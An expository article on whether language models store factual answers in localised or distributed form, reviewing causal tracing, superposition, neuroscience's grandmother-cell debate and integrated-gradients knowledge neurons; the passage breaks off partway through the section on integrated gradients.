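# Distributed versus Localised Representation of Factual Answers in Language Models

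## What it means for a fact to be localised or distributed

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Given "The capital of Ireland is", it will usually continue with "Dublin". The prompt does not contain that answer and the model has no table of capitals, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Researchers disagree about how the weights hold it. In the localist view, a small part of the network, perhaps a handful of units, holds the fact about Dublin. In the distributed view, many parts share it, and each part also helps to hold many other facts. The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct an outdated answer or delete a private one. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people who report "where" a fact is have often measured different things.

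### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model). Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total of what the layers have contributed at that position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

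Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component that do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. In the example, the model must produce its answer at the last position, which holds the word "is". That word carries no information about Ireland, so some attention head must copy that information there.

The other component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of vectors. The neuron uses one to detect a pattern in the residual stream and writes the other back to the stream in response. If h is the residual stream, k the detecting vector and v the written one, the neuron computes an activation a = f(k · h) and adds a · v to the stream, where f is a simple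 function whose output is near zero when h matches k poorly. (Many recent models give each neuron a second detecting vector, but the description is otherwise much the same.) The vectors k and v are weights, which stay fixed after training, while the activation a varies with the prompt.

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final position with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score s, and the model turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^s for each token by the sum of e^s over all tokens. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5 for "Dublin", 3 for "Cork" and 2 for "London", the probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. If an experimenter then interfered with the network and lowered the score for "Dublin" to 4, its probability would fall to about 67 per cent, but "Dublin" would still be the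 answer. An experimenter who looked only at the top token would therefore miss an effect that is clear in the probabilities.

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one number inside the network changes. If the gradient of Dublin's probability with respect to some neuron's activation is 0.02, raising that activation by 0.1 raises the probability by roughly 0.002. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to decide how to adjust them. Researchers also use gradients to study which neurons or weights an answer depends on, though a gradient is reliable only for small changes.

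### What a claim about "where" has to specify

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The format is older than language models. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) broke "chimpanzees like onions" into an agent, a relationship and a patient, with a separate group of neural-network units for each.

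The triple separates the fact from any sentence that expresses it. "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's seat of government is the city of" have the same answer, and a neuron that matters for only the first may have more to do with the phrasing than with the fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, object to the assumption that a fact sits in a few fixed neurons, since different phrasings can point to different neurons. A test therefore needs several phrasings of the same fact. It also needs prompts about related facts for contrast. A neuron that responds to "The capital of France is" as strongly as to the Irish prompt holds at most the relation. If it responds just as strongly to "The currency of Ireland is", it may hold only the subject.

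Whether a fact counts as localised depends on the choice of unit as much as on the prompts. A fact that involves every neuron in one layer out of 28 is localised if one counts layers but might be distributed if one counts neurons. Hinton and colleagues expected different parts of a network to handle different kinds of thing, with distributed codes inside each part, and described their scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Any fact is localised if the whole network counts as the location, so a claim of localisation has to state how many units it allows, such as five neurons out of several hundred thousand, for an experiment to be able to refute it.

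### Three senses of localisation

Even with the unit, the number and the prompts settled, "localised" can mean three things.

A fact has representational localisation if the activations of a few units are enough to identify the answer. In practice, this is tested by training a simple classifier on only those activations and checking whether it can identify "Dublin" on prompts outside its training set. If it can, those units carry the information, but other units may carry it too. Ruling that out would require a comparison with other groups of units of the same size.

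Causal localisation means that intervening on a few units changes the answer. The most common intervention is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. This tests whether the unit is necessary for the answer. To test whether the unit is sufficient, an experimenter can copy in its activation from the French prompt and see whether the model outputs "Paris". A unit can be sufficient without being necessary if the network has a backup.

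Editable localisation means that changing a small share of a model's weights changes its answer across different phrasings of a question, without changing its answers about other facts.

None of these implies another, which we can prove with three hypothetical neurons. The first is in the last layer and fires only at the position of the word "Ireland", and only when the fact about Dublin is relevant. An observer can read the answer from it perfectly. But no later layer can carry its output to the final position, so neither ablating the neuron nor changing its output affects the answer after "is".

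The second neuron fires at the final position whenever a prompt asks for a capital. Later layers depend on that signal to produce one, so ablating the neuron stops the model from answering "Dublin". But its activation is the same for Ireland as for France, so nobody could read the answer from it, and no change to its output could make the model answer "Cork" for Ireland while still answering "Paris" for France.

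The third neuron never fires, so it carries no information and ablating it has no effect. An engineer can nevertheless give it a new detecting vector that matches Ireland together with "capital", and a new output that promotes "Cork" strongly enough to outweigh "Dublin". This changes the answer by altering a few thousand weights at a site that never held the old fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) changed facts in real models by editing weights away from the place where existing methods had located them.

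### Two neurons, two facts

The choice of unit alone can determine whether a fact counts as localised or distributed. For example, suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and holds two facts. Fact A is represented by activity in the direction (1, 1), meaning both neurons at 1, and fact B by activity in the direction (1, −1). Later layers recover the strength of A as half the sum of the two activations, and the strength of B as half their difference.

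| State of the network | Activations | Signal for A | Signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A active, second neuron zeroed | (1, 0) | ½ | ½ |
| A and B active | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A and B active, first neuron zeroed | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A and B active, second neuron zeroed | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A and B active, direction (1, 1) removed | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

When only A is active, zeroing the second neuron halves the signal for A and creates a signal for B that the prompt did not call for. An experimenter who knows only about neurons would conclude that the network spreads A over both of them and that neurons are imprecise targets for intervention. Removing the direction (1, 1), by subtracting the part of the activity that lies along it, deletes A completely and leaves B at full strength. A is stored the same way in both experiments, spread over two neurons but along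 a single direction.

The table also shows how much a result can depend on the prompts. When both facts are active, the second neuron is at zero, so ablating it changes nothing, while ablating the first removes both facts. The prompts also affect what can be read from the neurons. If every prompt calls up exactly one fact, the second neuron alone identifies it, with a value of 1 for A and −1 for B. If some prompts call up both facts and others call up neither, a value of zero in that neuron could mean either case.

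Whether directions are a better unit than neurons remains open. Any single pattern of activity lies along some direction, so for a single prompt, any fact is automatically compact in directions. Calling a fact compact in directions is informative only if the same direction carries it across many prompts and removing that direction leaves other facts intact. Neurons differ from arbitrary directions because the function f acts on each neuron separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes a network somewhat more likely to line up what it represents with individual neurons. They call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has none, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

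### More facts than neurons

The two-neuron network has as many neurons as facts, and the directions for the two facts are at right angles. Elhage and colleagues use the word superposition only when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, and a fact it has recalled can count as one. In superposition, the features' directions have to overlap.

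*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colour. Two neurons represent red as (1, 0), green as (−½, √3/2) and blue as (−½, −√3/2), three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. Mixtures are weighted sums of these arrows, and some different mixtures have the same sum. A dark red, with one third of full red and nothing else, is represented as (⅓, 0), and so is a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The network can avoid this confusion only if no colour mixes all three. Superposition thus depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

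In the two-neuron network, removing A did not affect B, but here removing any one colour's direction weakens the other two, because their directions overlap with it. If we remove red's direction (1, 0), for example, green becomes (0, √3/2) and its signal falls to three quarters of its former strength.

Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn such arrangements through training. They trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The researchers thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from these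 results.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that when n features have well-spread directions across d neurons, a simple readout can identify the active features with high probability, as long as the number active at once stays within the order of d/log n. This result assumes that features switch on at random. A guarantee that covers every possible combination holds only up to the order of √d active features, which is about a hundred for 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants. Facts look like good candidates for sharing neurons in this way, since a prompt about Ireland's capital draws on very little of what a model knows about anything else.

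### Grandmother cells and distributed codes

Neuroscientists were debating these alternatives long before transformers existed. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the term "grandmother cell", meaning a neuron that responds only to one complex, meaningful stimulus, to a story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother and removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy wakes up remembering his father and the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but he cannot say who cooked them. The story has the elements of an ablation experiment, including probing questions and controls for related memories. Because it assigns 18,000 cells to one mother, even this caricature of localised representation does not require a concept to be stored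 in a single cell.

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same thing in 1967, calling the cells gnostic neurons. The rival view was ensemble coding, in which one cell responds somewhat to wrinkles, another to white hair, and only the pattern across the group identifies a particular grandmother. In 1972, Horace Barlow proposed an intermediate view, with a small number of "cardinal" cells for each percept.

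Hinton and colleagues gave the classic statement of the distributed view for artificial networks. In a local representation each entity has its own unit, while in a distributed one each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. To store a new item, the network changes a very large number of connections very slightly. The changes add up for the new pattern and mostly cancel for unrelated ones, so no particular place holds the memory. They do not cancel for similar patterns, so a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate that gorillas do. A local scheme needs an additional process to generalise this way, such as activation that spreads from the chimpanzee unit to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues conceded that such a scheme is hard to tell apart from a distributed one, because in both a single concept ends up activating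 many units. If they are right about storage, changing one fact should disturb similar facts more than unrelated ones, though a local scheme with enough spreading could produce the same result.

Recordings from the human brain later turned up cells that looked like Lettvin's. The best known responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but it also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used data on 1,425 units from 11 patients to estimate that a cell responds to about 0.54 per cent of stimuli. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to 50 to 150 of them, and each object would activate some five million cells. But a patient saw only 88 pictures in an average session. At that rate, a cell that responds at all will usually respond to just one or two pictures,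 and will look like a grandmother cell because so few were shown. A language model's neuron can appear too selective for the same reason if it is tested on a short list of prompts.

The debate over localist representation has continued. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) argues that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. Jeffrey Bowers had also claimed this, while David Plaut, James McClelland and Rodrigo Quian Quiroga opposed it. Roy considers a unit localist if it has meaning on its own. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (Roy, 2017) allows a localist code to use several neurons for one concept, provided each can be interpreted without looking at the rest. The first neuron of the two-neuron network fails this test because its value is 1 for both fact A and fact B.

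Barwich (2019) argues in *The Value of Failure in Science* that neuroscience mostly forgot about grandmother cells without disproving them, and that the idea was hard to assess because nobody had defined it precisely. It was never clear whether the cell should respond only to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether it should also respond to her voice and the smell of her house. Researchers on language models can more easily avoid this vagueness because they can record every neuron on any prompt and switch off whichever neurons they choose. Yona and colleagues did this in their search for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one named entity across different prompts about it.

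## How a language model computes a factual answer

An experimenter looking for the neurons that hold a fact first has to know where in the network to look. GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 480 combinations of layer and token position, each with an attention output and an MLP output. Much of the evidence about which of these matter for a factual answer comes from a method called causal tracing.

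### Causal tracing

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of it called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. One of the paper's prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual while the experimenter records the residual stream at every layer and position, along with the output of every attention and MLP layer.

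In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise is three times as large as the normal variation among such vectors. The model loses most of the information about which subject the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.

The restored run repeats the corrupted run with the same noise, except that the experimenter replaces the vector at one layer and one position with the corresponding vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute from this mixture of clean and corrupted activations. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried much of the information that the noise had destroyed.

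Writing P for the probability of the correct answer in each run, the method defines two quantities:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct answer had a probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run, so the noise lowered it by about 18.5 percentage points. Restoration raised the probability most at the last token of the subject in the middle layers (the early site) and at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers (the late site).

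| What the experimenter restored | Position | Layers | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs | Last subject token | Ten, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last subject token | Ten | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last prompt token | Ten, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

The late site was expected, because the model has to produce its answer at the last token. The discovery was the early site, which comes long before the model produces its answer. Restoring a single vector there recovered nearly half of the lost probability.

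That vector might carry only the subject's identity, which later layers could use to look up the answer elsewhere. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored the clean vector but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such change. So the MLPs in the middle layers turn the name into something the answer depends on, and this process is mostly complete by the higher layers. However, a clean vector for the Space Needle might restore its height and architect as readily as its city. Causal tracing of one prompt cannot separate a fact from everything else the model has retrieved about the subject.

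### MLPs as key-value memories

In 2021, Mor Geva and three co-authors suggested that an MLP acts as a key-value memory in which each neuron is an entry. The key is the vector the neuron uses to detect patterns in its input, and the value is the vector it writes. A neuron whose key matched "Space Needle" could write a value that promotes "Seattle", and a fact would then need only one or a few neurons.

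Meng and colleagues kept the lookup but changed the unit. Their key is the whole list of neuron activations that a subject produces in the layer, and the memory is the matrix W that converts those activations into the MLP's output. The simplest memory of this kind adds up one product for each stored pair of key k and value v:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Looking up a query q returns

Wq = (k₁ · q)v₁ + (k₂ · q)v₂ + …

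Suppose every key has length 1. If Ireland's key is at right angles to all the others, looking up Ireland returns only Ireland's value. If its dot product with Iceland's key is 0.2, the lookup also returns a fifth of Iceland's value. (Meng and colleagues assume a memory whose matrix minimises such errors over all stored pairs.) When keys are patterns across neurons, each fact is spread over every neuron active in its key, and each neuron serves many facts. "Key-value memory" can therefore describe a localised store or a distributed one, depending on whether each key is a single neuron or a pattern.

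A memory built by adding up such products is called Hebbian. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) shows how to construct MLPs that work this way. Each MLP compares a query with the stored keys, using a similarity function that is large for the matching key and small for the rest, and returns a sum of the values weighted by similarity. The construction proves that an MLP can store facts as overlapping patterns, though a trained network may store them differently.

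Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. They also changed individual facts in a model by altering one layer's matrix, which is called rank-one editing, but a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model had stored the old fact.

### Three stages of recall

GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the MLPs process "Needle" without access to the words that follow, "is in downtown". Nothing at that position indicates whether the answer will be the tower's city, height or architect. If the MLPs retrieve facts there, they have to retrieve many at once, and a later step has to select one.

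Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out such a sequence in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), using about 1,200 prompts for each model.

The model first enriches its representation of the subject. Geva and colleagues took the residual stream at the subject's last token and compared it with the model's vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the best-matching tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "comics", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, whereas the average of the subject's input vectors gave 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL. Setting the early MLP outputs at this position to zero for ten consecutive layers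 cut the share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

Next, information about the relation moves to the final token. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking the final token's attention to chosen positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to positions outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent, and this effect peaked in later layers. The final token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the prompt.

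Finally, attention heads extract the answer. Geva and colleagues translated each attention layer's output at the final token into vocabulary tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the top token in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLPs. When attention produced the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent token.

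Some of the knowledge appears to be in the attention heads. In 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of at least one head linked one of the subject's input tokens to the answer. These links involved 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. This is evidence against the idea that the middle MLPs hold the whole fact and attention only carries it to the end of the prompt.

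Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary readings are approximate, especially in early layers. Their knockouts are also coarse. Ten layers of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 MLP neurons, so the 88 per cent drop could come from a handful of neurons for each fact or from thousands.

### Several contributions to one answer

Geva and colleagues describe the final token as using the relation to query the subject's representation for the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found less selection than this account suggests. In *Summing Up the Facts*, they analysed 106 prompts covering ten relations in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They could calculate how much each component adds directly to the score of each possible answer because the residual stream is a running total and the final scores depend on it almost linearly. They also divided each attention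 head's contribution by source, meaning the positions it copied from.

Some heads, called subject heads, copy mainly from the subject and promote its attributes almost regardless of the question. One of them promotes "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads copy mainly from the words that express the relation. When the question asks for a country, they promote many countries, and largely the same ones whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the final token also promote answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. Subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent.

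A made-up example shows why adding these contributions can work. Given "Ireland has the capital city of", suppose that subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Dublin" and "Irish", while relation heads add 2 to "Dublin" and "Paris". "Dublin" is the only token that both groups promote, so it ends up with 4 and the others with 2 each. If these were the only possible tokens, "Dublin" would have a probability of 79 per cent. Without the relation heads, it would have 47 per cent, the same as "Irish".

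Chughtai and colleagues did find a few heads that copied more from the subject when the information they extract was relevant to the question, as the querying account predicts. These cases all involved facts about countries, and the researchers judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their data.

Removing the direct contribution of any one group raised the model's loss (a measure of how little probability it gives the right answer) for every relation reported. Without relation heads, the loss rose by 710 per cent on prompts about which country a landmark is in, but by only 11 per cent on prompts about a food's main nutrient. Even one model may not recall all facts in the same way.

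Chughtai and colleagues' percentages exclude several components that lower the correct answer's score. They also count only direct contributions, although a head's output can change what an MLP does afterwards. Chughtai and colleagues describe the boundaries between types of head as somewhat arbitrary. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) follows each head's contribution through an MLP, but this requires holding part of the MLP's non-linear response fixed, so the separate contributions add up only approximately to the MLP's actual output.

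The roles of the heads are also less distinct in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, although it copied only from the relation words. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had already moved information about the athlete to those words. When they blocked that movement, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete.

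### An attempt to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

None of this explains how the early MLPs turn a name into a set of facts. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, investigates this by studying how Pythia-2.8b recalls which sport an athlete plays. It uses 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. Athletes' names are useful here because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport, so the model has to combine them.

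Researchers isolated the part of the network that computes which sport an athlete plays. For an athlete whose name has two tokens, the first two attention layers bring the first name's vector to the position of the surname. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then process the combination, and after layer 6 a linear classifier can identify the sport from the resulting vector. The researchers could remove nearly everything else that happens at that position in these layers with little effect on the result.

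They could not explain what happens inside those five MLPs, each of which has about 10,000 neurons. One of the two ideas they tested was a single-step lookup, in which individual neurons detect a combination of first name and surname and write the sport straight to the residual stream. To test this, they compared a neuron's response to "Michael Jordan" with its responses to names such as "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith". The neurons that wrote the sport were already receiving input specific to the full name, so earlier neurons must have done some of the combining.

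The other idea was that the first few MLPs give every name its own arbitrary code, as a hash function does in computer science, and the later ones look up the sport for each code. Arbitrary codes contain no clue to the sport, so a classifier trained on some athletes' codes should do no better than chance on others. But accuracy on athletes outside the training set improved steadily through layers 2 to 4, where the coding was supposed to happen. That rules out a strict division between coding and lookup, though Nanda and colleagues still thought a looser version might be partly true.

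"Fact Finding" concluded that several MLP layers work together to look up which sport an athlete plays. After six or seven months of full-time work, its researchers had essentially given up, unable to localise the lookup to particular neurons or even to one layer. They also doubted that there was much to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone work out that George Brett played baseball, so training puts little pressure on the model to organise such facts in a way that people can follow.

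This is some of the most direct evidence for the distributed view, but it comes from one relation with three possible answers. Hundreds of athletes share each sport, so the study is a poor guide to facts with unique answers. With only 1,500 facts and about 50,000 neurons, many different accounts of the lookup could fit the data, as the researchers pointed out.

### What tracing can and cannot resolve

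Causal tracing has a similar problem with resolution. Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had almost no effect, so they restored ten layers at a time and plotted the result at the middle of the window. The MLP "peak at layer 17" means that restoring layers 13 to 22 together had the largest effect. All ten layers may contribute equally, or three may account for most of the effect. The curve would look broad and smooth in either case, because moving the window by one layer replaces only one of the ten.

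Testing combinations of smaller parts would settle this, but there are too many combinations to test. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces sets of components, counts 1,200 attention heads and 76,800 MLP output values in GPT-2 XL. These parts form about three billion pairs and far more groups of three.

Averages over prompts hide the fact that the best location to restore varies from prompt to prompt. When Meng and colleagues picked the best ten-layer MLP window separately for each prompt, restoring it raised the answer's probability to 23.6 per cent on average, close to the clean 27.0 per cent. The best fixed location for all prompts reached only 15.0 per cent. Picking the best result each time is bound to inflate the higher figure, but individual prompts also show the variation. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player",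 and part of "Mitsubishi" for the home city of "Mitsubishi Electric". Restoring only the last subject token would miss both.

The choice of noise mainly affects the size of the result. With noise a third as strong, the model answered nearly as well as it did without noise, so restoration had little to recover. Two other noise distributions gave smaller effects than the original, but the traces were still usable. Meng and colleagues considered the method robust to these choices.

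The choice of test can even reverse conclusions about attention and MLPs. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, which covers 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They first repeated the restoration test at the subject's last token. In GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs had the larger effects, as expected. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a strong effect.

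They then restored the clean residual stream but kept selected attention or MLP layers corrupted, choosing the layers where the restoration effects had been most concentrated. If the attention layers were essential in Qwen, keeping them corrupted should have removed much of the benefit of restoration.

| Model | Benefit lost by severing attention | Benefit lost by severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
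| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, attention mattered even less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues suspected that information was bypassing the severed attention layers, so they ran a third test, setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. This time, blocking the early attention layers seriously impaired the Qwen models, and the researchers concluded that these models store many of their facts there.

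The damage has another possible explanation. In Pythia, the first two attention layers combine the parts of a name. If Qwen's early attention layers do the same, blocking them would stop the model from recognising the subject, so it could not retrieve facts about it, wherever in the network they were stored. The third test also used a different measure, the number of the model's top 50 tokens that were related to the subject, while the other two used the probability of the correct answer. The results are good evidence that Qwen needs early attention for recall, but they do not establish that its attention weights contain the facts.

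The results do not correspond exactly to model family either. In the third test, Llama-3.2-3B also depended on early attention, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model derived from Qwen gave inconsistent results.

### The same two sites in newer models

Later evidence supports the two sites, despite the disagreement over attention. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) uses attribution patching, which estimates the effects of activation patching from gradients. It reports an early site at the subject and a late one at the end of the prompt in every language model tested. Both attention and MLPs were active at each site. LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model, showed only the late site. They apparently cannot use the early lookup for an entity they have to recognise from a picture.

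In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied tracing to masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Every position in these models can use information from both sides. Park and Jo compared two of them with left-to-right models of the same size: LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. Dream's training started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect, so 100 per cent means full recovery.

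All four models had an early site at the subject's last token, where MLPs contributed most, and a late site dominated by attention. In Qwen and Dream, early attention also contributed, consistent with the restoration results of Choe and colleagues, but less than the MLPs did.

The early site was weaker in the diffusion models. Tracing gives sharper results for facts to which a model assigns high probability, so Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still only 18 to 57 per cent as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 per cent as high as Qwen's. They inferred that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. This would make sense for positions at least, because every token of a name in a diffusion model can attend to the whole name, whereas only the last token can in a left-to-right model. Restoring one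 token may then recover less because the others normally contribute too.

Park and Jo checked their tracing results for the diffusion models in two other ways. First, they multiplied each MLP output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to that output, to estimate how much it contributes. Second, they set MLP outputs to zero over ten-layer windows and measured how far the log-probability fell. They compared each method's ranking of the layers at the subject's last token with the ranking from tracing, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream for the gradient method, and 0.95 and 0.98 for zeroing the MLP outputs.

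The knockout matters most here because it tests necessity, while tracing tests only sufficiency. Both point to the early-to-middle MLPs. But all three comparisons used ten-layer windows, which cover more than a third of the network in Dream, and they give no evidence about individual neurons. Gradients and tracing also do not always agree. Meng and colleagues tried integrated gradients on GPT-2 XL, but found the method very sensitive to local features and could not use it to recover the large-scale pattern that tracing had shown.

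## Finding the neurons behind an answer with integrated gradients

Causal tracing narrows the source of a factual answer to a window of about ten layers, which in GPT-2 XL still contains 64,000 neurons. Ablating them one at a time would take a separate run of the model for every neuron on every prompt. Gradients require much less computation, because one backward pass through the network (the calculation also used in training) gives the gradient for every neuron. Integrated gradients turns these gradients into a score for each neuron. The best-known claim that a fact depends on a handful of neurons is based on these scores.

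### Why a single gradient misleads

Suppose the probability of an answer depends on one neuron's activation w, with P(w) = 1 − e^(−w), and that w = 3 on some prompt. The probability is then 0.95. If the activation were zero, the probability would be 0, so the neuron accounts for the full 0.95.

The gradient of P is e^(−w), which is 1 when the neuron is off, 0.37 at w = 1 and only 0.05 at w = 3. A common quick estimate of a neuron's contribution multiplies its gradient by its activation, which gives 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 at w = 3. This estimate is far too low because the neuron is saturated, meaning its activation is so high that small changes to it hardly affect the output. A curve that gets steeper as w increases makes the estimate too high. If P(w) = 0.1w², the probability at w = 3 is 0.9, but the estimate is 1.8, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1.

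Both errors arise because a gradient describes a function only near one point. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, presents integration as the remedy. The experimenter gradually raises the activation from zero to its actual value and adds up the gradients along the way. In the first example, the integral of e^(−w) from 0 to 3 is 1 − e^(−3), or 0.95, which is the neuron's whole contribution.

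In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With 20 equal steps and the gradient measured at the end of each, the sum in this example is 0.88. This is slightly less than the integral because the curve is flatter at the end of each step than at the start.

### From scores to knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied this idea to BERT, a transformer from Google that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. One of their facts was (Ireland, capital, Dublin), which they turned into prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They scored each neuron at the position of the blank with the formula

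Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's actual activation on the prompt, α rises from 0 to 1, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter sets the neuron to αw̄. They approximated the integral with 20 steps:

Attr(w) ≈ (w̄/20) × [∂P(w̄/20)/∂w + ∂P(2w̄/20)/∂w + … + ∂P(w̄)/∂w]

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. Some of these neurons might respond to the prompt's grammar or to a particular word in it, so they compared different phrasings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that most phrasings shared. They called these knowledge neurons. The phrasings came from ParaRel, a dataset with 27,738 suitable facts in 34 relations and an average of 8.63 sentence templates per relation.

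For each relation, Dai and colleagues first required 70 per cent of a fact's phrasings to share a neuron, then raised or lowered this threshold five points at a time until the average fact had between two and five neurons. Their reported average of 4.13 neurons per fact is weak evidence of how BERT stores facts, because the procedure was set to produce a number in that range. The threshold is more informative. Other researchers who repeated the search had to lower it to about half of the phrasings for facts about a person's field of work.

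### One neuron at a time or a whole layer

Taken literally, the formula changes one neuron and leaves everything else in the network to run as usual. Integrating a function's gradient from one point to another gives the difference between its values at the two points, so

Attr(w) = P(w̄) − P(0)

This is exactly the drop in probability from zeroing that one neuron. On this reading, integrated gradients is a slower way to do an ablation experiment, because the 20-step sum takes 20 runs of the model, while zeroing a neuron takes only one extra run.

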